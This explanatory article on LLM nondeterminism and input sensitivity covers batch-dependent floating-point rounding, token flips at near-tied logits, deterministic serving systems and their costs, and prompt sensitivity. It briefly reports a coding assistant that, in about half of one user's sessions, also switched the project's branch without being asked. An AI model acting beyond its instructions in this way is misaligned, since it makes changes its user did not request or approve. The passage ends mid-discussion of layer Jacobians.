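# Input Sensitivity and Nondeterminism in Large Language Models, and What They Mean for Prompt Optimisation

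## Two reasons why a language model's answers vary

A large language model takes a prompt, such as a question, a page of instructions or a whole conversation, and continues it one small piece of text at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and document-processing pipelines all work this way. Their answers vary for two separate reasons. The same prompt can produce different text on different runs. A trivial change to the prompt, such as a synonym or an added space, can also produce very different text, even on a system that always gives the same output for the same prompt.

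The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the user expected one answer and got another. But they arise at different points in the system, and a setting that makes repeated runs give the same answer doesn't stop a change in wording from changing that answer.

### From prompt to text

A language model works on numbers, so a tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and spaces), each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model that Jones (2026) examined in detail in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. An extra space that a human reader would skip over usually changes the sequence of numbers the model receives.

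The model looks up a list of numbers for each token (its embedding) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Training settled the weights in those layers beforehand, and generating text does not alter them. What comes out at the end is one score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting outside the model. Suppose the prompt is "The sky this morning is" and only three continuations matter, with made-up logits of 5.0, 4.0 and 2.0.

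| Temperature | "blue" (logit 5.0) | "grey" (logit 4.0) | "clear" (logit 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

A low temperature exaggerates the lead of the top token and a high one flattens it, but the order stays the same.

A decoding rule now picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. People also call it temperature zero, because the formula approaches it as T goes to zero. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 "grey" would come up about one time in four. Many systems shorten the list of possible tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%.

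The program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the whole computation again on the longer text, until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes this loop as two rules: draw a token y from softmax(z(s)/T), where s is the text so far, then replace s with s followed by y. Each token can therefore affect the ones drawn after it. For example, if the program draws "grey", a mention of an umbrella becomes more likely in the next sentence.

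Designers add randomness to token selection on purpose, because always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding) often works badly in long open-ended text. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* reviews evidence that greedy text turns generic or gets stuck in loops, because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of another. One comparison there uses perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Human writing scored 12.38 and nucleus sampling 13.13, while greedy text scored around 1.5, which makes it far more predictable than the human writing.

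### A fixed calculation, then a draw

The model computes the probabilities for the next token without any randomness. Its weights are fixed, so the same tokens in the same order should give the same logits. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) therefore treats the forward pass (one run through the layers) as a deterministic update rule. Randomness enters only when the decoder draws a token from those probabilities.

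The draw is random only in a limited sense. As a commenter on the Linux news site LWN points out, the software uses a pseudo-random number generator, which computes its numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed yields the same numbers, so once the seed is fixed, the prompt and seed together determine the sampled output.

Small demonstrations support this. Bakshi (2025), in *The Term “Non-Deterministic” and LLMs*, ran one prompt a hundred times through SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model, with greedy decoding, and all hundred outputs were identical. The essay *Nondeterminism's not the problem* includes a script that asks Llama 3.1 8B for a one-sentence story about a broken robot. A second run repeated the first word for word at temperature zero, and also at temperature 0.7 with the seed fixed at 42. Without a fixed seed, the robot was named Echo-9 in one run and Echo-5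 in the next, and its last words also changed.

Neither demonstration is strong evidence about a busy commercial service, because Bakshi sent his model one request at a time and two runs of a script are a tiny sample. On shared servers, the results of the arithmetic can vary slightly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the server processes a request in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. The same prompt should in principle always produce the same probabilities, but ensuring this in practice takes some care.

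### Nondeterminism and input sensitivity

Nondeterminism means that the same input to the same model can give different outputs on different runs. Input sensitivity means that a small change in the input, such as a paraphrase, can cause a large change in the output. For example, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute found that a single space at the start of a prompt can be enough to change a model's output, according to VentureBeat's *Why LLMs are vulnerable to the butterfly effect*.

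A system can have either property without the other.

| | A small input change has a small effect | A small input change can have a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Same input, same output** | A formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit | A cryptographic hash function; a language model with greedy decoding and exactly repeatable arithmetic |
| **Same input, output may differ** | A kitchen scale whose reading wobbles by a gram | A language model that samples at temperature 1 |

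A function can be both deterministic and sensitive to small changes in its input. A hash function, for example, computes a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always has the same fingerprint, but changing one character produces a fingerprint that looks nothing like the original. Software engineers rely on both properties daily.

Unpredictability is distinct from nondeterminism. The essay *LLM assisted coding is not deterministic does it matter* (2026) classes weather as deterministic but only partly predictable, and casino odds over many trials as nondeterministic but predictable, since a casino can forecast its earnings but not a single spin. Sampled text is predictable in the same way, because someone who asks the same question fifty times can estimate how often each answer comes up. Repetition doesn't help with input sensitivity, since fifty greedy runs of one prompt give the same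 answer fifty times and don't show whether moving a comma would change it.

How much each kind of variation contributes depends on what one measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled 12 models 100 times on each of 10 creativity prompts, producing 12,000 outputs. Differences between prompts explained 36.43% of the variance in originality, and the choice of model explained 40.94%. For fluency, the quantity of output, prompts explained only 4.22%, while repeated draws from the same model accounted for 33.70%. The prompt share covers every difference among the ten prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of trivial rewording. Because a third of the variance in fluency came from repeated draws, testing each prompt once cannot show whether a higher score reflects a better prompt or a lucky draw.

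Whether two outputs count as different also depends on what is compared, because a system can be nondeterministic in its wording but fairly steady in its answers. In a test that ICLR Blogposts cite, GPT-3.5 answered a 100-question multiple-choice exam at temperatures from 0 to 1. Its texts became less similar as the temperature rose, but its accuracy stayed flat.

### What chaos means in mathematics

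Mathematicians have a name for one extreme form of deterministic sensitivity, and a rule simple enough for a pocket calculator shows it. Take a number x between 0 and 1, compute 4x(1−x), and feed the result back in. This is a case of the logistic map, x → 4x(1−x), a member of a family of rules that biologists have used to model animal populations. Starting from 0.3 it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943, and it gives exactly those numbers every time. A second run from 0.300001 goes like this:

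| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

For ten steps the two runs are practically the same. By step 20 they have nothing to do with each other.

Each step multiplies a tiny difference by the steepness of the rule at the current x, which is the absolute value of 4(1−2x). Here that factor is 1.6 at the first step, 2.72 at the second and only 0.30 at the third. Over a long run the geometric mean of the factors is 2, so the difference doubles only on average. Twenty doublings turn a millionth into roughly one, and the difference can grow no larger because x stays between 0 and 1. Making the starting value a thousand times more exact delays this by only about ten steps.

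The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. While the difference between them is still small, a starting difference d becomes roughly d·e^(λn) after n steps. If the difference grows by an average factor of 2 per step, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. Nearby trajectories diverge when λ is positive and converge when it is negative.

Chaos is then bounded and non-repeating deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. This definition excludes the rule x → 2x, which doubles every difference but whose values grow without bound. It also excludes random processes, because they are not deterministic.

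Jaca and colleagues compare language models to chaotic systems, with the prompt as the starting point and each new token as a step. The analogy is inexact because different prompts are at least one token apart, so they cannot be arbitrarily close as two numbers can, and because each step of generation ends in a choice from a list of tokens. Jones measured positive Lyapunov exponents, but in a modified loop that feeds back a weighted average of token embeddings instead of a chosen token. This leaves open whether ordinary generation is chaotic in the strict sense.

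### Near-ties between tokens

In greedy generation, a small numerical difference changes the text only if it changes which token is chosen. Whether it does depends on the logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits at that step.

Suppose the leading token has a logit of 7.00 and the runner-up has 6.00, a gap of 1.00. If a disturbance raises the runner-up by 0.05, greedy decoding still picks the leading token. But if the runner-up starts at 6.98, a gap of 0.02, the same disturbance raises it to 7.03, and greedy decoding picks it instead. This is a token flip, a step at which a small disturbance changes the chosen token.

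After a flip, the two runs have different words in their inputs, which is a larger disturbance than the earlier 0.05, and every later step starts from that difference. Some flips change nothing else, as when "large" replaces "big" and the rest of the sentence stays the same. But a flip from "Yes" to "No" at the start of an explanation will probably change everything after it.

Nondeterminism and input sensitivity can both change a model's answer by shifting its logits. Rounding differences on a server can shift them slightly even when the prompt stays the same, and rewording the prompt shifts them too. When the top two tokens have nearly equal logits, either shift can change which token the model picks, and a reader can't tell from the resulting text which one was responsible.

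The gap also determines the odds in sampling. At temperature T, the odds of the leading token against the runner-up are e^(gap/T) to 1, so at temperature 1 a gap of 1.0 gives about 2.7 to 1 and a gap of 0.02 gives almost even odds. Farid checked this exponential dependence on twelve repetition loops in GPT-2, an older open model, using the gap between the repeated token and its best competitor. At low temperatures, the logarithm of the probability of leaving a loop fell linearly as 1/T rose, at a rate of 1.05 to 1.12 times the loop's logit gap.

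### A dispute over words

Many practitioners use "nondeterminism" both for varying answers to the same prompt and for answers that change with the prompt's wording. PromptLayer, a company that sells prompt-management tools, defines the term in its glossary entry *Non-determinism (LLM)* as the same prompt yielding different outputs, but also lists prompt sensitivity among its key aspects. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, the software writer Fowler (2025) recommends asking a model a question more than once, perhaps in varied wording, and comparing the answers. He suggests that software engineers may be joining other engineers in a world of non-determinism. A post on ICLR Blogposts describes a system that handles one prompt and fails on a nearly identical one as "effectively non-deterministic from the user's perspective".

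It is reasonable to use a single word for both causes, because users experience either one as being unable to count on what the model will do. In *The other kind of nondeterminism*, Boreham (2026) describes having the coding assistant Claude Code work through a series of bug reports. He made the same request each time, which was to fix the bug, propose the change and merge it after approval. In about half the sessions the assistant then also switched back to the project's main branch, which he had not asked for. Boreham presumes that slight differences in context were responsible. He may be right, but the bug changed from session to session and he describes nothing that held the random draws fixed, so his observation cannot separate the two causes. Most users cannot separate them either, because nobody in the middle of a long conversation supplies exactly the same input twice.

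A team that uses "nondeterminism" for both kinds of variation may expect temperature zero or a fixed seed to fix both. It can spend weeks making the output repeatable and then find that customers who phrase the same question differently still get different answers.

Other writers therefore keep "nondeterministic" for variation between runs. Bakshi thinks people who use the word often mean instead that it is unclear which input will produce the output they want. He calls this an ill-posed inverse problem, a term from mathematics. One starts from a desired answer and looks for a prompt that produces it. There may be no such prompt, there may be many, or the answer may change a lot when the prompt changes slightly, and only this last difficulty is input sensitivity.

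*Nondeterminism's not the problem* goes further with the example of a compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine code, that picks at random which processor registers to use. Its output file would differ on every run but would always do what the programmer wrote. Making a language model fully deterministic, by contrast, would leave it as unreliable as before, because no specification defines what a prompt must do, as one does for each statement in a programming language. A commenter on LWN made a similar argument. When geofft (2026) noted in *Preferred form of modification* that language models can run deterministically, the commenter replied that this didn't matter because nobody can predict how a change in the input will affect the output.

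The narrow usage gives each problem its own test. Repeating one prompt tests for nondeterminism, and varying the prompt while holding the random draws fixed or averaging over them tests for input sensitivity. The weakness of this usage is that "the model is deterministic" can be true without reassuring a user whose results got much worse after a change of punctuation. Some who favour the narrow usage call the remaining variation "chaotic", which distinguishes it from randomness but implies exponential growth that they have seldom measured. "Input sensitivity" doesn't imply such growth, and it names what the user can observe.

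The distinction matters for improving prompts because the common method is hill climbing, which means making a small change, keeping it if the score on some test questions improves, and repeating. *SPLICE* (2026) describes prompt optimisation as a walk over a graph in which neighbouring prompts differ by one edit, with greedy hill climbing as one rule for choosing the next step. *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (2025) points out that such a walk assumes small edits cause proportionally small changes in performance. That assumption may not hold for a model with high input sensitivity.

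## Making the same prompt give the same answer

An engineer whose application answers the same prompt differently on different runs can check the sampling settings, the model and text behind the interface, and the server's arithmetic. It makes sense to check them in that order because settings take a minute to check, while arithmetic can take weeks to fix, and random draws at temperature 1 would hide any rounding differences.

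### Settings, model versions and hidden text

Temperature zero removes the random draw. At higher temperatures, a fixed seed makes the draw repeat only if the server ties its random numbers to the request. According to LMSYS, PyTorch's standard sampling function does not guarantee this when a server handles many requests together. LMSYS describes a replacement in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. The new function uses the seed to compute a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each token in the vocabulary, adds these numbers to the temperature-scaled logits, and picks the token with the highest total. This method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability, and the same logits and seed always give the same token.

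If answers still differ, the provider may have put a new version of the model behind the old name, or moved it to different hardware or software libraries. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS* that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI's interface returns a code called the system fingerprint, which helps customers notice changes to the system.

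The text may also have changed. Many applications add material that the user never sees, such as standing instructions, today's date or search results, so the same question typed on two different days may reach the model as different tokens. The resulting variation is input sensitivity, not nondeterminism. To rule this out, the engineer can log complete requests and compare two that gave different answers. The log won't show anything the provider adds, but the engineer can make changes on the provider's side unlikely to affect the comparison by sending the same request twenty times within a few minutes, since a model update or a new hidden instruction rarely falls in that window.

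### Why the order of addition matters

If those twenty answers differ at temperature zero, the likely cause is rounding. Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. In that format, the sum of 1230 and 23.4 is stored as 1250 instead of 1253.4.

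In ordinary arithmetic, computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first step. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The laboratory also added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

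A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, usually on a GPU, a processor that splits the work across many cores. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the GPU programs in a model's normal forward pass add these numbers in an order fixed in advance. When a short script multiplies the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU, every result is identical to the first, bit for bit. Some other GPU programs add partial results as the cores finish, which makes the order unpredictable. This is a popular explanation for why a model's answers vary, but it doesn't apply to the normal forward pass.

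### How other people's requests change the sum

The batch size changes from run to run because it depends on how many people are using the service. A GPU is more efficient when it works on many requests at once. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured 845 tokens per second with ten requests in progress and 931 with eleven. Servers therefore add new requests to the batch and remove finished ones between tokens.

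The batch size in turn affects the order of addition. A kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, divides its work to keep all the cores busy. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a request whose computation includes adding four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two cores. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum so that each core adds two of the numbers. If there are four requests, both cores have enough work without splitting, so one core adds all four of the request's numbers in sequence. If the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and each result is rounded to three significant digits, the two orders give different answers.

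| Requests in the batch | Order of addition | Rounded steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a + b) + (c + d) | 1000 + 4 → 1000; 4 + 4 = 8; 1000 + 8 → 1010 | 1010 |
| 4 | ((a + b) + c) + d | 1000 + 4 → 1000; 1000 + 4 → 1000; 1000 + 4 → 1000 | 1000 |

The exact sum is 1012. The number formats used in practice keep more digits than this example, so the errors are smaller, but they still arise in matrix multiplication, in attention (the step that combines information from different tokens) and in the rescaling of values between steps. These errors can change the logits slightly, which is enough to flip the token when the top two candidates are nearly tied.

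Only the shape of the batch affects the answer, not the text of other users' requests. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests would produce the same outputs, but each user controls only one of those requests. Thinking Machines Lab says this is the main reason answers vary on nearly all commercial services, and that servers built on other kinds of processor have the same problem.

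### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab tested the explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. This split produced only two groups, so most of the 80 versions must have come from later splits.

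The laboratory then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant versions, in which a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is good evidence that dependence on the batch caused the variation, because the variation stopped when the researchers removed that dependence. The test covered one prompt on one model, but LMSYS saw the same pattern with Qwen3-8B. In 50 trials of each test, SGLang's normal mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs for a single prompt, while its deterministic mode never gave more than one.

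Researchers had documented the variation before they agreed on its cause. Joshi and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which accuracy on the same test questions changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Those figures are dated, since they describe older models on services without batch-invariant kernels, but they showed that the variation could affect scores as well as wording.

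### How often batching flips a token

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching one token at a time. They ran fixed passages through Qwen2.5-0.5B and recorded the model's top choice at each position. They ran each passage twice alone, the second time as a control, and once in a batch of 32. The top choices were identical in the two solo runs, but differed between the solo and batched runs at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%.

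Every one of the 62 flips happened where the logit gap was below 0.05.

| Logit gap | Positions | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 8,979 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 14,090 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 8,166 | 0 |

Even among the near-ties, fewer than one position in twenty flipped. In about half of all positions, batching did not change the gap because the error was small enough to be rounded away.

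A flip rate of 0.19% per token matters because an answer has many tokens and one flip can redirect the rest. If steps are independent, a 500-token answer has about a 61% chance of containing at least one flip (1 − 0.9981⁵⁰⁰).

Treating flips as independent is a simplification, since some passages contain many near-ties and others almost none. A later experiment in the same study allows a rough check. It compared a small model's answers to 256 school mathematics problems, again alone and in a batch, and found 197 flips, an average of 0.77 per answer. Independent flips at that rate would affect about 54% of the answers, and the observed share was 53.8%. The simplification therefore seems to introduce little error for short answers like these, which averaged 119 tokens.

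After one token flips, the two answers usually stay different. Gond and colleagues ran several hundred requests through Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then under normal load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for most requests almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the second.

The 0.19% figure comes from float16, a format that uses 16 bits per number. In a separate comparison of three formats, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that precision made a large difference.

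| Number format | Bits for the digits | Typical change in the logit gap | Flips in 32,640 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 0.000012 | 0 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.011 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.084 | 320 |

Each bit of precision removed doubles the size of a rounding step. Bfloat16 has three fewer bits of precision than float16, so its smallest possible change should be eight times larger, and the measured ratio was exactly eight. At bfloat16's flip rate of nearly 1% per token, a 500-token answer would almost certainly contain a flip.

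Other settings mostly mattered less. The typical size of the change varied by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64 requests. But at some passage lengths, batching had no effect. Passages of 512 tokens gave identical results at every batch size tested. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 changed nothing, while batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at about 54% of positions. An engineer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the server was repeatable. A measured flip rate therefore means little without the text length and batch size.

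### Training the model to avoid near-ties

Since flips happen at near-ties, a model with fewer near-ties should flip less often. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to produce one by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − gap)

L_CE is the standard loss, which rewards the model for predicting the right token, and λ sets the weight of the penalty in the second term. The penalty is zero when the gap between the top two logits is at least m, and grows as the gap shrinks below m. The researchers set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured disturbances, because in the worst case the top logit falls by that amount while the second rises by it.

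After ordinary fine-tuning, 53.8% of answers to the mathematics problems differed between solo and batched runs. The penalty reduced that share to 38.1% and the number of flips by 35%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller values of m reduced accuracy less, by 1.3 points at the lowest setting, but prevented fewer flips.

The penalty did not improve the worst case. The remaining flips occurred at the same typical gap as before, 0.125, and a few occurred at gaps above 0.5. (These runs used bfloat16, whose coarser rounding can overturn larger gaps than float16 can.) The benefit also did not carry over to programming problems. All the training experiments used very small models, so the size of the trade-off in a large one is unknown. More than a third of answers still vary with this method, so it is not a solution for a team that needs identical output, though it could reduce the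 work of a system that detects and repairs flips.

### What repeatable serving costs

The simplest remedy is to process each request alone, but this loses the efficiency of batching. Most alternatives keep batching and control the order of addition in another way.

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Attention is the hardest case, because it has to combine stored results for every earlier token. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different number of pieces at another, depending on how many cores are free. Thinking Machines Lab's version always uses pieces of 256, so it splits the same tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. SGLang's deterministic mode builds on these kernels, and vLLM, another open-source serving program, has its own batch-invariant mode.

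LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, lets flips happen and then repairs them. It works in three steps:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary fast way.
2. It runs the model over those tokens again in a batch of fixed shape, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch it keeps the token from the second run, discards everything after it and continues from there.

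The second run is fast because the model can check many tokens in parallel, whereas it must generate them one by one. A related system, MarginGate, reduces the work further by checking only the steps with a small logit gap. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that these were 18.56% of steps on Llama-3.1-8B.

CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch shape constant instead. It processes each prompt by itself, then generates tokens in a batch that always has 256 places, with filler in the empty ones. Most standard kernels compute every place in a batch the same way when the batch size is fixed, so CoRun can use them unchanged.

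*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) fixes the choice of kernels in advance and adds a machine-checked proof that scheduling and the reuse of stored results cannot alter the logits. The last option, 32-bit arithmetic, requires no new software, but every calculation needs more computing resources.

The developers measured the overheads below themselves, with two exceptions. The second figure for SGLang comes from Gond and colleagues, and the estimate for 32-bit arithmetic comes from Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty.

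| Remedy | Cost or speed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, first version | 42 to 55 seconds for a job that normally takes 26 | Every request pays, whether or not it needs repeatability |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% more time on average; 24–36% lower throughput in a later test | One request that needs repeatability slows the whole batch |
| LLM-42 | Within 3% of normal speed when one request in 11 needs repeatability | Repairs become frequent on some models |
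| CoRun | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Wasteful when few requests are active |
| Vosti | 1.36 to 3.19 times the generation speed of vLLM's batch-invariant modes | Slower than SGLang's deterministic mode; one GPU only |
| 32-bit arithmetic | About twice the memory and computation | Makes flips very rare without ruling them out |

The right method depends mostly on how many requests need repeatable answers. When Gond and colleagues added one such request to ten ordinary ones on SGLang, throughput for all eleven fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. With LLM-42, throughput was 911 tokens per second because it checked only the request that needed a repeatable answer.

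The two teams disagree about how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs repeatability. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and a batch-invariant baseline. Differences between the tests could explain this. Gond and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model on which LLM-42 had to regenerate at most 11% of tokens. Zhao and colleagues saw it reject 18% of tokens on a model of similar size and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. They suggest that a tiny rounding difference in such a model can send a token to different parts, which changes the calculation far more than rounding alone would. Each team was also testing a rival's system, so an engineer would do well to repeat the comparison on their own model.

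The figures for 32-bit arithmetic don't guarantee identical answers. Zero flips in 32,640 positions is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 11,000, which would affect 4 or 5% of 500-token answers. The true rate is probably much lower, because the disturbances were almost 900 times smaller than in float16. Zhao and colleagues also cite research in which higher precision reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

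### Deterministic modes that are not quite deterministic

A setting labelled "deterministic" may not guarantee identical results in every situation. Qin and colleagues checked whether the logits stayed bit-for-bit identical when they varied four things: the batch, the size of the pieces the server splits a long prompt into, whether the server processes a token as part of a prompt or generates it, and whether it reuses stored results from an earlier request.

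On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons with either of two attention kernels. SGLang's deterministic mode also passed them all with one kernel, but with the other, only 3 of the 384 comparisons between reading a token and generating it matched. On Gemma3-4B, all four combinations of mode and kernel failed some comparisons in every category. One cause was a kernel that chose its method based on the longest text in the batch, so another user's long document could again affect the result.

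Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The test is stricter than most users need, because logits can differ in the last bit without changing any tokens, and Qin and colleagues say the mismatches aren't necessarily bugs. But a team that relies on such a mode should still test it with its own model and kernels.

CoRun and Vosti both assume that the model, hardware, software versions and number format stay the same, so even with a proof, upgrading to a new GPU can change the answers again. Repeatability is also no evidence of correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition.

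### The case against a single answer

Joshi and colleagues argue that repeatable output is the wrong goal, because a language model represents a probability distribution over answers and forcing it to give one answer hides most of what it can do. A single answer doesn't show how uncertain the model was or what other lines of reasoning might have reached a better result, and it can miss rare but dangerous outputs. Suppose a model gives harmful instructions in 1% of sampled answers to a prompt. Greedy decoding may never reveal this, however often a tester repeats the prompt, while 300 sampled answers have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

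One study tested 17 models on four language tasks, using both the original questions and reworded versions. For each model, it compared one greedy answer with a majority vote over ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7, and measured how much of its original accuracy the model kept on the reworded questions. Anthropic's Claude kept 85–91% of its accuracy with voting and 79–82% with greedy decoding, and the other models mostly showed the same pattern.

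The voting method used ten answers and the greedy method used one, so some of the advantage may come from pooling answers rather than from a single sampled answer being better than a greedy one. A more basic problem is that the experiment tests greedy decoding, whereas batch-invariant kernels make the arithmetic repeatable. A server with repeatable arithmetic can still sample at any temperature. A tester can draw 300 answers with 300 different seeds, find the harmful ones, and reproduce each one exactly by reusing its seed.

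Accidental variation is also a poor way to learn about a model's uncertainty. If the top two tokens were the only candidates and their logits differed by 0.5, sampling at temperature 1 would pick the runner-up almost 40% of the time. In the float16 measurements, batching never caused a switch to the runner-up at gaps that large. Rounding errors reveal only near-ties, so seeing the range of possible answers requires deliberate sampling.

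Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging, regression tests (which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work) and some kinds of training. They object mainly to making these modes the default for deployment and evaluation. They want the default to be a stable distribution, in which each kind of answer keeps appearing at about the same rate, and stable meaning, in which the substance stays the same even if the wording varies.

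### Debugging, audits and training

Repeatability helps with debugging, because some faults appear only when certain requests share a batch, and an engineer who cannot reproduce a fault has trouble finding it. Gond and colleagues say it also helps with safety audits and regression tests, where a reviewer may need to get exactly the output that someone else saw. They add that many other uses gain nothing from repeatability and that creative ones benefit from variety, which is why LLM-42 makes it optional for each request.

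Reinforcement learning provides a more technical reason. A model generates answers, a program scores them, and the training software makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The standard "on-policy" method assumes that the answers come from exactly the model in training. In practice, one program generates the answers and another recomputes their probabilities. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) explains that the two programs use different kernels, batch shapes and divisions of work across processors, so they can add numbers in different orders. They then assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical weights.

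Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect of this mismatch by training a model on mathematics problems in three ways. With the mismatch uncorrected, the model's scores collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly with a standard correction that reweights each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities. It also went smoothly without the correction when repeatable arithmetic made both programs produce identical numbers.

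Determinism also lets researchers repeat a whole training run. LMSYS reports two independent runs on Qwen3-8B with identical curves, and vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run on a smaller Qwen model in which the generating and training programs matched bit for bit. Without determinism, a researcher who changes one setting and gets a better model can't be sure that the change caused the improvement.

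Repeatability seems worth the overhead in tests, audits and training, but not where nobody will need to reproduce an answer. LMSYS similarly recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

### A slightly different prompt

All of these guarantees apply to one fixed prompt. CoRun guarantees the same output for two requests with the same prompt and seed, and Vosti's definition of determinism has the same condition. If the second prompt contains an extra space, neither system guarantees the same answer.

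On a repeatable server, one run of each version of a prompt is enough to show whether the wording changed the answer, but repeatability does not reduce the effect of the wording. Joshi and colleagues report that models which appeared perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed on paraphrased or reordered ones. With batch-invariant kernels, the request to hear about Richard Feynman gave the same answer a thousand times. Adding "please" to it could change which of the two nearly tied options the model picks for his birthplace, and the server would then repeat the new answer every time.

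## How a small change in the input becomes a different answer

For an added "please" to change a model's answer about Feynman's birthplace, the difference between the two prompts has to pass through all the model's layers, shift the logits and change a token. Researchers mostly study this process with disturbances much smaller than a word. They add tiny numbers to the prompt's embeddings and follow the effect through the layers and the generated text. They use this method because they can set the size of the disturbance exactly.

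### What each part of a layer does to a disturbance

The Jacobian describes how a layer changes a very small disturbance to its input. It is a table of slopes, which give the change in each output number per unit of change in each input number. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs doubles any change in the first number and halves any change in the second. A disturbance of 0.01 then becomes 0.02 if it affects the first number, or 0.005 if it affects the second. The Jacobian's spectral norm is the largest stretch in any direction, which is 2 here. A layer with a spectral norm above 1 enlarges some small disturbances but may shrink others.

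Jaca and colleagues measured Jacobians in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers that represents each token as 1,536 numbers. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. In every layer, this block enlarged disturbances in at least one direction. On average, it also enlarged disturbances in random directions, except in the first few layers, and this average effect grew stronger towards the end of the network.

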